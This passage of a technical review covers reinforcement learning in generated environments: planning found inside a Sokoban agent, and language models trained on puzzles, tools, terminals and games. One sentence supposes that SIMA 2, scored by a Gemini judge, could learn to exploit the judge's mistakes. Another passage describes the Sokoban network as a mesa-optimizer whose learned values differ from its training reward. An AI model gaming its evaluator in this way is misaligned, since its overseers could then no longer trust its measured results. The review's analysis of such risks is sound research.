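AdA's steady improvement with network size also has yet to be tested in open-source work. Vintix II has more weights than AdA, but it learned from recorded data, and Polubarov and colleagues say they had less than one unit of training data per weight. Research on language models suggests that about 20 units per weight is optimal. Polubarov and colleagues call for a systematic study of how such models improve with size and data.

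The open experiments also omit the competing and cooperating players that shaped much of XLand's training, and they compare agents with other algorithms rather than with people. The claim that AdA adapts at a human-like speed therefore still depends on DeepMind's own comparison.

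## Sokoban: internal planning found in a trained agent

The most detailed evidence that training on generated levels can produce internal planning comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. Researchers have decoded an agent's future moves from its network's activity, changed those moves, and traced much of the mechanism that produces them.

### A puzzle with permanent mistakes

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and must push every box onto a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Pushing a box onto the nearest target earns an immediate reward even if it blocks the way to another box. An agent that looks ahead can avoid this mistake.

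Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, released a set of generated levels called Boxoban. Each level has four boxes and four targets on a 10×10 grid with walls around the edge. The "unfiltered" set has 900,000 training levels and 100,000 test levels. For the medium set, the team generated new levels and kept those that a small trained agent failed ten times. The hard set contains 3,332 levels that a stronger agent also failed ten times.

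The agent sees the whole board. It earns 10 points for solving the level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 point for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step. An episode ends after 120 steps.

### A network that repeats its computation

Guez and colleagues trained a network called DRC, for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a separate list of 32 numbers for each square in each layer. Small filters update each square's numbers using those of the square itself and its eight neighbors. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three such layers and runs through them three times before every move. Each run is called a tick. If s is the memory, i the processed image and f one tick, then

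sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ).

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the agent's weights using only the rewards. The designers did not build in a search algorithm or a component that predicts the next board.

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen unfiltered levels. A ResNet, a deep network without memory, solved 96%, which suggests that most unfiltered levels don't require repeated computation. An agent that simulates future moves with a learned model solved 84%, and a network built to imitate a classical planning algorithm solved 56%. The best DRC agents reached 95% on medium levels and 80% on hard ones.

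The team also trained agents on subsets of 10,000 and 1,000 levels. With 10,000, the generalization gap was 6.5 percentage points for DRC(3,3) but 33.5 for DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick. With 1,000, agents solved fewer levels even in their own training set. Guez and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a natural curriculum, as Cobbe and colleagues did for a similar result in Procgen. When levels had seven boxes instead of four, the larger network's success rate fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for the smaller one.

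Guez and colleagues judged planning by an agent's behavior, specifically whether it handles many layouts, learns from few levels and makes use of extra time. To test the use of extra time, they made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised DRC's success on medium levels by about 5%, but did not help a recurrent network without the board-shaped memory. The gain suggests that DRC refines something over repeated ticks, but not that it compares possible futures.

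### Reading future moves

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) agent for 250 million steps and examined it with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that compute weighted sums of a network's internal numbers. A linear probe can do so little computation itself that it succeeds mainly when the network already represents the answer in a simple form.

For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Most probes took as input only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for that square, so each needed 32 × 5 = 160 weights. The correct answers came from the agent's later behavior.

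The probes did far better than similar probes given the board itself. Adding the numbers from neighboring squares helped only a little, so the network evidently stores what will happen on each square at the matching position in its memory.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured how far ahead such predictions reach. They trained a DRC(3,3) for two billion steps and tested similar probes on hard levels. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its predictions that are correct with the share of actual moves it finds, was 86%. A probe that always answered "never" would score poorly on this measure.

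These representations concern the future, unlike most of what Stooke and colleagues decoded from the XLand agent. But even an agent that follows fixed habits has a predictable future, so Bush and colleagues also examined how the predictions form and whether they influence the agent's actions.

### One level, tick by tick

Bush and colleagues designed a set of levels around a trap. The agent starts next to a box, and a target lies beyond the box at the entrance to a dead-end corridor. A second box and its target are at the far end of the corridor. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns a point but seals the corridor, which makes the level unsolvable.

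In the published examples with a corridor 14 squares long, the plan decoded after three ticks is to push the first box onto the target, which is the trap. Without intervention, the agent does this and fails. The researchers make it stand still for five steps, which gives the network 15 ticks. Meanwhile, the decoded route grows backward from the far box, along the corridor toward the entrance. Once the route reaches the entrance, it includes the target square, which the agent must cross to get in. The plan then changes to pushing the first box aside. When the agent is allowed to move, it solves the level.

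The agent needed more time for longer corridors. To solve at least half of the levels, it needed no extra steps at length 2, two at length 10 and three at length 14. A search that advances a few squares per tick would produce this pattern. A heuristic such as "do not push a box into a corridor entrance" should work equally fast at any length.

In other levels, routes grew forward from boxes, or from several boxes and targets at once, as in bidirectional search, which starts from both ends. The network also revised its plans. When two routes led to the same target, it redirected one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, it found a way around, but when they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes kept the longer route. These are selected examples from hand-designed levels, so they do not show how often each kind of revision occurs.

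### Changing the plan

To test whether the decoded plans influence behavior, Bush and colleagues edited them. A probe has a list of weights w for each answer, and adding that list to the numbers g stored at a square,

g′ = g + w,

makes the network represent that answer more strongly there. The team used levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. They added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type, with edits of similar size from untrained probes for comparison.

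| Layer edited | Agent's route | Untrained probe | Box's route | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes' results had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the advantage is less certain in the weakest case, the box's route in layer 1. The edits also changed the plan the probes decoded, which suggests the agent took the long route because it had formed a different plan.

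Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024, trying to change single moves at arbitrary points in ordinary hard levels. Editing the box representation changed the agent's action as intended in 49% of cases, or 82.5% if a case counted as a success when any of the three alternative directions worked without obviously trapping the box. Editing the agent's own route worked in only 7% of cases, or 21% by the more lenient count. The box plan therefore seems to come first, with the agent's route largely following from it. When the researchers stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan.

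### Pacing before a push

The DRC agent sometimes walks in a loop and returns to its starting point without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 such loops on medium levels, and most began in the first five steps. The agent loses 0.1 points with every step, but the researchers proposed that the loops give the network extra ticks to work out its plan before an irreversible push.

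Several results support this. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 score was 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes without one. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and by 0.60 outside them. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of steps standing still, the agent went on to follow its original course for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of levels.

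The team also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more the agents stood still, while the total number of steps they spent waiting or walking in loops stayed about the same. Training thus seems to have rewarded the delay itself, though some loops are probably accidental. In levels that the agent solved only with six extra steps, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early without them.

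### How routes grow and compete

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for the mechanism in the network's weights. DRC(3,3) has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every square. The researchers identified 59 of these channels as path channels. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and others cover steps 10 to 50. The network can therefore plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

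Erasing what the path channels carried over from one step to the next cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%.

The network builds a plan in four stages, which overlap in time:

1. **Starting.** Filters that detect boxes and targets create short pieces of route next to them.
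2. **Extending.** Other filters copy a high value to the next square in the channel's direction, or backward from a target. Filters that continue straight are stronger than those that turn, so the network tries straight lines first.
3. **Retreating.** Walls produce negative values, which the same filters carry back along the route. This erases its last steps and lets another branch grow.
4. **Choosing.** Where routes call for different directions on the same square, each direction's signal suppresses the others until only the strongest is left.

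A simplified calculation shows how a small initial advantage can decide the route in the last stage. Suppose "down" has a strength of 0.6 and "right" has 0.5. In each round, the network multiplies each signal by 1.5 and subtracts 0.8 times the other, setting negative results to zero. After one round the strengths are 0.50 and 0.27, after two they are about 0.53 and 0.01, and after three "right" is at zero.

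The team tested these stages by interfering with them. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the suppression between directions left both active. In one large level, changing the negative values at a wall to positive ones stopped the retreat, and the planned route ran through the wall. Across 512 levels, such edits prevented the retreat in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones.

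The researchers also used their knowledge of the mechanism to fix a failure. The network solved long zigzag levels only up to a 15×15 grid, because the signal faded as routes grew longer. When they made the filters that maintain and extend routes 1.2 times as strong, it solved them up to 25×25. They also found path channels, extension filters and suppression between directions in four other DRC(3,3) networks they had trained separately.

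### What the network compares

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. They could not find a value for each plan in the network's activity, and the extra time a level required was only weakly related to the number of positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. The 2025 study, however, found rival routes active at the same time and a mechanism that chooses between them.

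The network chooses between routes in a cruder way than by comparing predicted returns. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues placed two unfinished routes in its memory, 7 and 13 squares long, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one because its signal arrived stronger. It normally selects short routes only because they connect first. Still, it extends possible routes, detects where they are blocked and selects one before the box moves, which amounts to a limited form of internal planning.

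The 2025 paper also describes the network as a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for this kind of learned search system. It treats the strengths of the path signals as a learned value function, which differs from the training reward because it ignores the penalty for each step. This is the most debatable part of its interpretation, because the preference for connecting boxes to targets may just be a product of how the filters extend routes, rather than an objective that the network represents.

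The account of the mechanism is also incomplete because it does not explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why a small, irrelevant change to a level sometimes alters the plan. In one simple level from the 2024 study, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target until time runs out.

### Other networks and other games

DRC suits this kind of planning because its memory is a map of the board, its filters move information between neighboring squares, and it repeats the same computation at every tick. Taufeeque and colleagues also found plans in DRC(1,1) and in a ResNet, which has no memory. DRC(1,1) formed similar plans and improved them with extra time, but it was worse at predicting distant moves. The ResNet represented future box moves with an F1 score of 84.5% on medium levels. It computed a new plan at every move, improving it from layer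 to layer, and solved 59% of medium levels, compared with 77% for DRC(3,3). A network can therefore represent a plan without repeated ticks, although the evidence for the ResNet comes from prediction, which is weaker than evidence from editing the plan.

Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet that plays Sokoban, and preliminary evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan, where the player collects food while ghosts chase it. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

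More recent studies have used similar probes on transformers, with weaker results. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested how well probes could predict upcoming tokens (words or parts of words) in a language model's output. On general text, accuracy fell with distance, and eight tokens ahead it was no better than a guess based on how common each token is. The paper concludes that representations suitable for planning are specific to certain tasks, and it looks for them in rhyming text. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a transformer learned to predict goal-directed behavior in a grid world. Probes of its middle layers identified the current subgoal with about 50% accuracy. This shows that the network represents a destination, but not that it compares routes to it.

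*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists criteria for emergent planning that closely follow the Sokoban findings, such as predictions over several steps and routes that grow from both ends. One criterion requires the representations to be in ConvLSTM layers, so researchers would have to change the list before applying it to a transformer.

Sokoban may matter as much as the network. The board is fully visible, moves have predictable effects, and a single wrong move can make a level unsolvable, so training strongly rewards working out a route in advance. In XLand, by contrast, the agent could undo most mistakes, and trial and error often worked. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings would also have to build a map before it could plan. Researchers could separate these influences by training DRC on versions of Sokoban where the player can pull boxes or sees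 only nearby squares, then checking whether the same path channels develop.

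## Pretrained models in generated environments

Most agents in earlier sections began with random weights, so they learned nearly everything they could do from generated tasks. Since 2025, many researchers have instead started with a pretrained language model, a network that has already learned to predict huge amounts of text. Some of these models also process images. The environments now include puzzles, software tools, computer terminals and video games. The model acts by writing text, such as an answer, a command or a keystroke, and a program usually checks the result.

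### Puzzles that get harder with practice

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) introduces 400 environments built by hand. Each has a question template, a program that generates problems and a program that checks answers. They cover arithmetic, logic puzzles, graph problems and many tasks adapted from programming contests. The model has to solve the problems without running code.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In one environment, the generator differentiates a random function, and the model has to find a function with that derivative. The checker only has to differentiate the model's answer. In another, the model sorts a list of about 3 × 1.1ᵈ numbers at difficulty level d, which is 3 numbers at level 0 and about 20 at level 20. If x of the N numbers are in the right place, the reward is (x/N)¹⁰. A list of ten with two numbers swapped gets a reward of 0.8¹⁰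 ≈ 0.11.

Difficulty matters a great deal because of how the model learns. It attempts each problem 16 times, and the advantage of an attempt with reward r is

A = (r − average reward of the 16 attempts) / their standard deviation.

If all 16 attempts at a problem earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from it. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the model's success rate is p, this happens with probability p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶. That is about 85% when p is 0.01 or 0.99, and almost zero when p is 0.5. The most useful problems are therefore those the model solves about half the time, which also have the highest learnability.

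RLVE adjusts the difficulty of each environment separately. Training starts at level 0. Once the model answers at least 90% of recent problems correctly at the highest level in use, the algorithm adds the next level. It draws problems evenly from the top four levels and drops the easier ones.

To test this, Zeng and colleagues trained a model on sorting or multiplication alone, with fixed ranges of difficulty. With levels 0 to 1, the model mastered all the problems and stopped learning. With levels 0 to 100, few problems were suitably difficult. They then trained four models on 256 environments at once. After 400 training steps, the highest level in use ranged from 0 to 12 depending on the environment, so no single range suited them all. A fixed range of 0 to 20 covered all those levels but consistently gave worse results.

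### More environments or more problems

The team set aside 50 of the 400 environments for testing and generated 50 problems from each. They trained models on collections of 1, 4, 16 or 256 other environments, with the same setup each time. The smallest collection contained only multiplication. The next added division, sorting and a number game, and each larger collection included all the smaller ones.

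Zeng and colleagues repeated this with four models. One had 7 billion weights and no training beyond pretraining. The others had 1.5 billion weights and had already been trained on reasoning problems, two of them by reinforcement learning. All four scored higher on the unseen environments as the collection grew. The scores are plotted but not listed, so the size of each gain is hard to state exactly.

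The multiplication environment never runs out of new problems, so a shortage of data cannot explain why it was not enough. A model that practices only multiplication gets better at one procedure, however many pairs of numbers it sees. It gets no practice at searching a graph or backtracking from a wrong guess in a puzzle, which are skills that additional environments reward directly.

Larger collections may have done better only because they were more likely to contain an environment similar to any given test environment. Some test environments closely resemble training ones. For example, the test includes finding a minimum spanning tree (the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network), and the largest training collection includes counting such trees. The experiment also used only one collection of each size, so a different single environment might have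 done better than multiplication.

The benefit also seems to extend to outside benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose scores had leveled off after more than 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems. Training it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU hours raised its average score on six math, coding and logic benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, compared with 0.49 points from another 3,600 GPU hours on the original problems.

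### The same number of problems in four environments

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, trained Qwen3-8B Base, an 8-billion-weight model, on 20,000 problems, either all from one environment or 5,000 from each of four. In the single environment, the model writes a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. In the other three, it predicts a program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or finds an input that makes a program fail a test.

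Spreading the training problems over four environments clearly improved scores on two math benchmarks, although all the problems involved code. On a coding benchmark, the model trained on four environments did slightly worse with one attempt per problem (pass@1) but better when one success in ten attempts was enough (pass@10). Training on one environment had improved performance on easy coding problems but worsened it on medium ones, and training on four avoided this side effect.

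The small loss on pass@1 is unsurprising, since the coding benchmark also requires writing programs and the second model had a quarter as much training in that. The gain in math could come from variety in general or from one environment that suits math, such as working out a program's output step by step. Training on each of the four separately would help distinguish these explanations. The team also reports gains for a Llama model, but it compared the four environments with 25,000 real contest problems, so that result does not isolate the effect of variety.

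More problems of the same kind brought little benefit in this study too. Increasing the number of real contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000 did not produce proportional gains, and scores leveled off early in both cases.

### Fifty to 85 sets of tools

In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) generate environments in which a model handles requests, such as booking a hotel, by calling software tools. One AI agent searches online for real services to imitate, another writes the database and tools, and a third tests them and reports errors. The agents built 85 environments with 842 tools, from which the team generated 2,575 training conversations.

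Xu and colleagues also trained models on random subsets of 50 and 75 environments. Scores on BFCL, a test of tool use over several turns, rose with the number of environments for all three model sizes. The gain from 50 to 75 was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, which they interpret as diminishing returns. However, the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would be smaller even if every environment contributed equally. They also do not say whether they kept the number of conversations constant, so the gains may have come from more training data rather than more environments.

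The table shows BFCL scores for the full set of 85. In the imitation stage, the models learned from conversations in which a larger model used the tools.

| Weights | Before training | Imitation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 16.75% | 23.25% | 18.33% | 28.38% |
| 4 billion | 33.50% | 44.25% | 41.38% | 48.50% |
| 8 billion | 41.25% | 46.50% | 44.35% | 49.00% |

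Imitation alone produced more than half of the total improvement at every size. The scores therefore reflect the value of both the environments and a skilled teacher.

The number of environments is a poor predictor of model performance when their quality differs. A set of 526 environments gave lower BFCL scores than EnvFactory at both model sizes compared, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Another set, with 191 environments and more than four times as many training tasks as EnvFactory, gave better results at 1.7 and 8 billion parameters but worse results at 4 billion.

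### Generated work at a computer terminal

In *Endless Terminals*, Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026) generated 3,255 tasks for a model that types commands into a computer terminal. A language model first wrote a request, such as analyzing a log file, along with hidden details of the correct result. It then built a virtual computer containing the necessary files and wrote tests for the finished work. Finally, OpenAI's o3 model attempted each task 16 times, and the researchers discarded the tasks it never solved, which were about half of the candidates.

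The team trained three models with PPO, giving a reward of 1 if the final tests passed and 0 otherwise. The table shows success rates on new generated tasks and on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of tasks written by people.

| Model | Generated tasks, before | Generated tasks, after | TerminalBench, before | TerminalBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% | 18.2% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% | 53.3% | 2.2% | 3.4% |
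| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 42.6% | 59.0% | 1.1% | 6.7% |

After training, Qwen2.5-7B solved five times as many of the generated tasks, but only about one more of TerminalBench's 89 tasks. Most of what it learned evidently applied only to tasks like those in training. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that the generated tasks resemble programming contests more than the vague requests people make.

They conclude that simple reinforcement learning succeeds when the environments scale. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because they compared models before and after training and did not vary the number of tasks. A run with 300 tasks might have done nearly as well. *SETA* (2026) has since released a larger collection of over 4,500 terminal environments, counting each task as an environment. By the same count, their collection has 3,255.

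The o3 filter removes impossible tasks, but it also removes solvable ones that are too hard for o3, and it does not adapt to the model being trained. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a recent shift toward methods that do adapt and traces the idea to earlier work on unsupervised environment design.

### A model that writes its own environments

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) trains one language model as both designer and agent. The designer writes a complete environment as a Python program, with one function that starts an episode and another that takes an action and returns an observation and a reward. The agent then plays in that environment. The designer can therefore invent new rules, whereas the designers in most earlier regret-based methods only chose settings within rules that people had written.

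The designer also writes a hint, which may describe a useful strategy but must not reveal the exact answer. The agent then plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and

estimated regret = average return with the hint − average return without it.

The same model, given a hint, replaces PAIRED's second agent. In one published environment, the average return rose from 0 without the hint to 1 with it, so the estimated regret was 1. In another, it rose from 0.30 to 0.65, for an estimated regret of 0.35. Mastered and impossible environments both score near zero, as they do with true regret.

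A high score does not guarantee a useful environment. If a game depends on a secret that the agent cannot work out, a hint that narrows down the secret raises the return even though the agent can learn little from the game. The hint can also mislead the agent, and for the two smaller models, the estimate was below zero for long stretches of training.

In practice, regret makes up less than half of the designer's reward:

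designer's reward = 0.4 × regret + 0.6 × difficulty score,

with regret scaled to between 0 and 1 and negative values set to zero. The difficulty score is highest when the agent wins 40 to 60% of its games without the hint. Much of the reward thus favors medium success rates, as learnability does.

The designer also receives passages sampled from 15,000 math and science documents, to draw ideas from, and earlier environments where regret was high, to write variations on. Liu and colleagues trained models of three sizes this way and tested them on eight benchmarks: two math competitions, science questions, coding and four sets of puzzles. They also trained the same models on two fixed collections. The table gives average scores.

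| Model | Before training | Fixed set written by the same model | RLVE's environments | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE's lead over RLVE's environments was less than 2 points for the smaller models and 5.3 points for the largest. The larger lead was partly because training on RLVE's environments lowered the largest model's math competition scores. About four fifths of the largest model's improvement with SPADE came from the four puzzle benchmarks, which are the most similar to the games it had trained on.

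Training without the documents reduced the largest model's average from 58.3 to 53.5, and training without the memory of earlier environments reduced it to 53.2. Without the documents, the designer at one point wrote the same rotating-maze game 41 times in a row. Limiting the designer to two kinds of skill instead of six reduced the average to 53.7. When the designer was neither trained nor given a memory, the agent scored 40.5, well below its score before any training, so practice in generated environments can make an agent worse. Training on a fixed collection of environments written by the stronger GPT-5.5 produced an average of 53.0, but this setup also lacked the memory, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of adapting environments to the agent.

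Liu and colleagues also replaced the designer's reward with one based on how far the agent's success differed from its recent average for that skill. The result was 55.9, worse than with the original reward. But the original reward combined regret with the difficulty score, so it is unclear how much the hints contributed.

The same approach worked for tool use, where it raised the largest model's average on three benchmarks from 53.3 to 61.1. In the tool-use tests, the team compared SPADE with other systems' published scores and did not retrain the models on fixed environments, so the evidence that SPADE outperforms fixed collections comes from the games.

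### Commercial games and worlds made of video

In *SIMA 2*, DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained a version of the language model Gemini to play 3D video games. The agent takes the screen as input and writes keyboard and mouse actions as text. It can also write out its reasoning or talk to the player. It trained in three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim. Most of its training data came from people playing these games. It was then trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, which also came mostly from people. SIMA 2 therefore relied less on generated tasks than the other systems in this section.

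In the training games, SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor and came close to experienced human players under the same time limits. Some of these limits were as short as three seconds, and the players did better without time limits.

The team measured performance in two games the agent had not trained on: ASKA, a Viking survival game, and Minecraft, with 50 tasks involving combat, mining and crafting. The team reports that SIMA 2 generalizes robustly to unseen environments and can complete non-trivial tasks there. ASKA has new visuals, menus and rules, but like several of the training games, it involves gathering, crafting and building.

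The team also placed SIMA 2 in worlds generated by Genie 3, a model that turns a text description or a starting image into a scene the agent can move through. Genie 3 generates each new view in response to the agent's actions, without relying on a hand-written game. It can therefore produce far more varied worlds than XLand's tiles and blocks, including photorealistic streets and landscapes. But these worlds have no list of objects and positions that a program could use to check whether the agent has succeeded.

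SIMA 2's self-improvement loop avoids this problem by using Gemini as the judge. One Gemini model proposes a task, the agent attempts it, and another model scores the attempt. The agent then trains on this experience. The team reports that SIMA 2 learned new skills this way in an unfamiliar environment without further human demonstrations, and that the loop also worked in Genie 3 worlds. However, an agent trained this way could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is harder when a program checks the state of the game.

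### New skills or existing ones

A pretrained model's training data already includes text about sorting, terminal commands and Minecraft. If its scores rise after training in generated environments, it may have learned something new or may just be using existing skills more reliably. The XLand agent's success on new games did not raise this question, because its skills all came from XLand.

One way to test whether training taught a model a new skill is to give the original model many attempts at the same problem. If it solves the problem 5% of the time, it has about a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate on the first attempt to 60%, the improvement looks dramatic, although the original model could already find the solution. Success on problems that the original model fails even after a great many attempts would be evidence of a new skill.

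Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues that applied this kind of test to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Training did not improve the many-attempt scores, so Yue and colleagues doubted that it extends what the original model can do. Later methods have raised those scores, in one case by making the training problems more varied. The code study's higher pass@10 with four environments is consistent with this, but that result compares two trained models, and ten attempts are too few to reveal the original model's rarer successes.

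RLVE controls for prior skills in a different way, by starting both runs from the same model. Training in the new environments raised the score by 3.37 points, while continued training on the original problems raised it by 0.49. Pretraining alone cannot explain this difference. The new environments produced it, but they may have done so by drawing out skills the model already had and the original problems had not drawn out.

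Comparing SIMA 2's two test games provides another partial check. Gemini's training data contain a great deal about Minecraft and presumably much less about ASKA, which first became available in June 2024. Success in ASKA is therefore harder to attribute to knowledge of that game, though it could still depend on what Gemini learned about survival games in general.

None of these experiments fully separates new skills from existing ones. A stronger test would use environments with invented rules that no text describes, and compare the model's performance over hundreds of attempts before and after training. Training an identical network from random weights would also help, but that network would first have to learn to read the instructions.

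The terminal experiments show that performance can depend heavily on what the model already knows. The model with the best final score on TerminalBench had first learned from 15,000 records of a stronger model's work. It still failed many tasks in specialized fields such as cryptanalysis and bioinformatics, where Gandhi and colleagues found it lacked the necessary knowledge.

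## Performance and the number of environments compared

Agents trained on more levels, worlds or environments did better on unseen tasks in nearly every experiment that varied the number. The table collects the results from earlier sections. XLand is missing because its developers never varied only the number of tasks.

| Case | Unit counted | Range | Held fixed | Effect on unseen tasks | Still rising at the top? |
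|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, small network | Levels | 100 to 16,000 | 256 million steps | 66.8% to 87.6% solved | Yes |
| CoinRun, deeper network | Levels | 100 to 16,000 | 256 million steps | 66.6% to 97.8% solved | Barely, after 8,000 |
| RandomMazes | Mazes | 1,000 to 256,000 | 256 million steps | 68.1% to 99.2% solved | No, flat from 128,000 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | Levels | 100 to 409,600 | 2 billion steps | 2.2 to 15.2 points | Yes |
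| Procgen | Levels of one game | 100 to 100,000 | 200 million steps | Gap closes with up to 10,000 levels | Depends on the game |
| Sokoban, DRC(3,3) | Levels | 1,000 to 900,000 | Game and network | Gap of 6.5 points with 10,000; 99% solved with 900,000 | Little room left |
| AdA | World–game pairs | 200 million and 25 billion | 25 billion steps, same teacher | Higher scores, mainly at the 20th percentile | Unknown, only two sizes |
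| AnyMDP | Random worlds | 100 to 128,000 | 128,000 training sequences | Best gain from experience up from 17.9% to 84.8% | No, flat from 10,000 |
| RLVE | Puzzle environments | 1 to 256 | Training setup | Higher scores for all four models | Yes |
| Code problems | Environments | 1 and 4 | 20,000 problems | Better in math, mixed in coding | Unknown, only two sizes |
| EnvFactory | Sets of tools | 50 to 85 | Unclear for training data | Higher scores for all three models | Yes, with a smaller last step |

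The results in these rows are not directly comparable, because CoinRun's unseen levels came from the same generator as its training levels, while RLVE's unseen problems came from 50 environments that the models had not trained on.

### Three meanings of "more environments"

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three practices that researchers call environment scaling. Trajectory scaling collects more experience of much the same tasks under the same rules. Task scaling adds goals, constraints or starting conditions but keeps the rules. Environment scaling proper adds rule sets, which differ in the available actions, their effects, what the agent observes or the feedback it gets. An agent must be able to detect the difference by acting, so rewriting a game's code without changing how it plays does not count.

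By this scheme, the CoinRun, maze, Procgen and Sokoban experiments are all task scaling. The Procgen experiments use 100 to 100,000 levels of a single game, so the number of rule sets is always one. AnyMDP adds rule sets because each world has its own table of what actions do. EnvFactory adds them by adding tools. AdA's pools mix new layouts with new rules.

The number of environments in RLVE depends on what counts as an environment. RLVE is described as having 256, but the model always writes an answer and receives a score, so they could also count as one environment with a single set of rules and 256 kinds of task. If each problem counts as an environment, even RLVE's smallest collection, which contains only multiplication, has an unlimited number.

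The effect of training longer without adding levels varied widely. On 200 levels of Heist, longer training barely changed the score on unseen levels. In Sokoban, Guez and colleagues trained DRC(3,3) on 900,000 levels, and the share of unseen levels it solved rose from 80% after 20 million steps to 99% after a billion. Longer training evidently helps when the training set is varied enough that the agent can't simply memorize it.

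Zhang and colleagues argue that agents need to train on new rule sets to cope with changed rules, but accept that more tasks may be enough where the rules stay stable. Their paper is a position paper, so the evidence has to come from experiments like those in the table. AnyMDP and the code study are the most informative because they kept the amount of training data constant. Zeng and colleagues trained two copies of one model with identical setups, one on RLVE's 400 environments and the other on DeepMath-103K, a large set of math problems. The copy trained on RLVE scored about 2 percentage points higher on average across six benchmarks. However, RLVE also adjusted its difficulty to the model and covered more than math, so the number of environments may not explain the whole difference.

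### AdA's 125-fold increase

AdA's larger pool has 125 times as many tasks as the smaller one, but only 12.5 times as many worlds and 10 times as many games (12.5 × 10 = 125). The total number of worlds and games, which are generated separately, rose about tenfold, from 54,000 to 550,000.

Variety appears more valuable when it is measured by the number of games than by the number of tasks. Suppose the score rose by 0.06 from the smaller pool to the larger, which has 10 times as many games and 125 times as many tasks. The gain is then 0.06 for each tenfold increase in games but, since 125 is about 10²·¹, less than 0.03 for each tenfold increase in tasks.

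The agents trained on at most about 11 million tasks from either pool. That averages up to 2,800 tasks per world and 220 per game in the smaller pool, and up to 220 per world and 22 per game in the larger one.

### A bound on the generalization gap

Statistical theory suggests that the generalization gap should shrink as the training set grows. If a policy is fixed before the levels are drawn, its average return on n random levels typically differs from its true average by an amount proportional to 1/√n. But a trained policy is selected using the levels, so it may happen to suit those particular ones.

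A common proof, which *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (2022) applies to sampled environments, deals with this by covering all candidate policies at once. In its simplest form, with K candidates and returns between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

gap ≤ √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

For a million candidates and δ = 0.05, increasing the number of levels from 100 to 10,000 reduces the bound tenfold, from 0.30 to 0.03.

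Neural networks can represent far more than a million policies. A network with one million 32-bit weights has up to 2^32,000,000 possible combinations of weights. With fewer than about 11 million training levels, the bound would then be above 1 and therefore useless.

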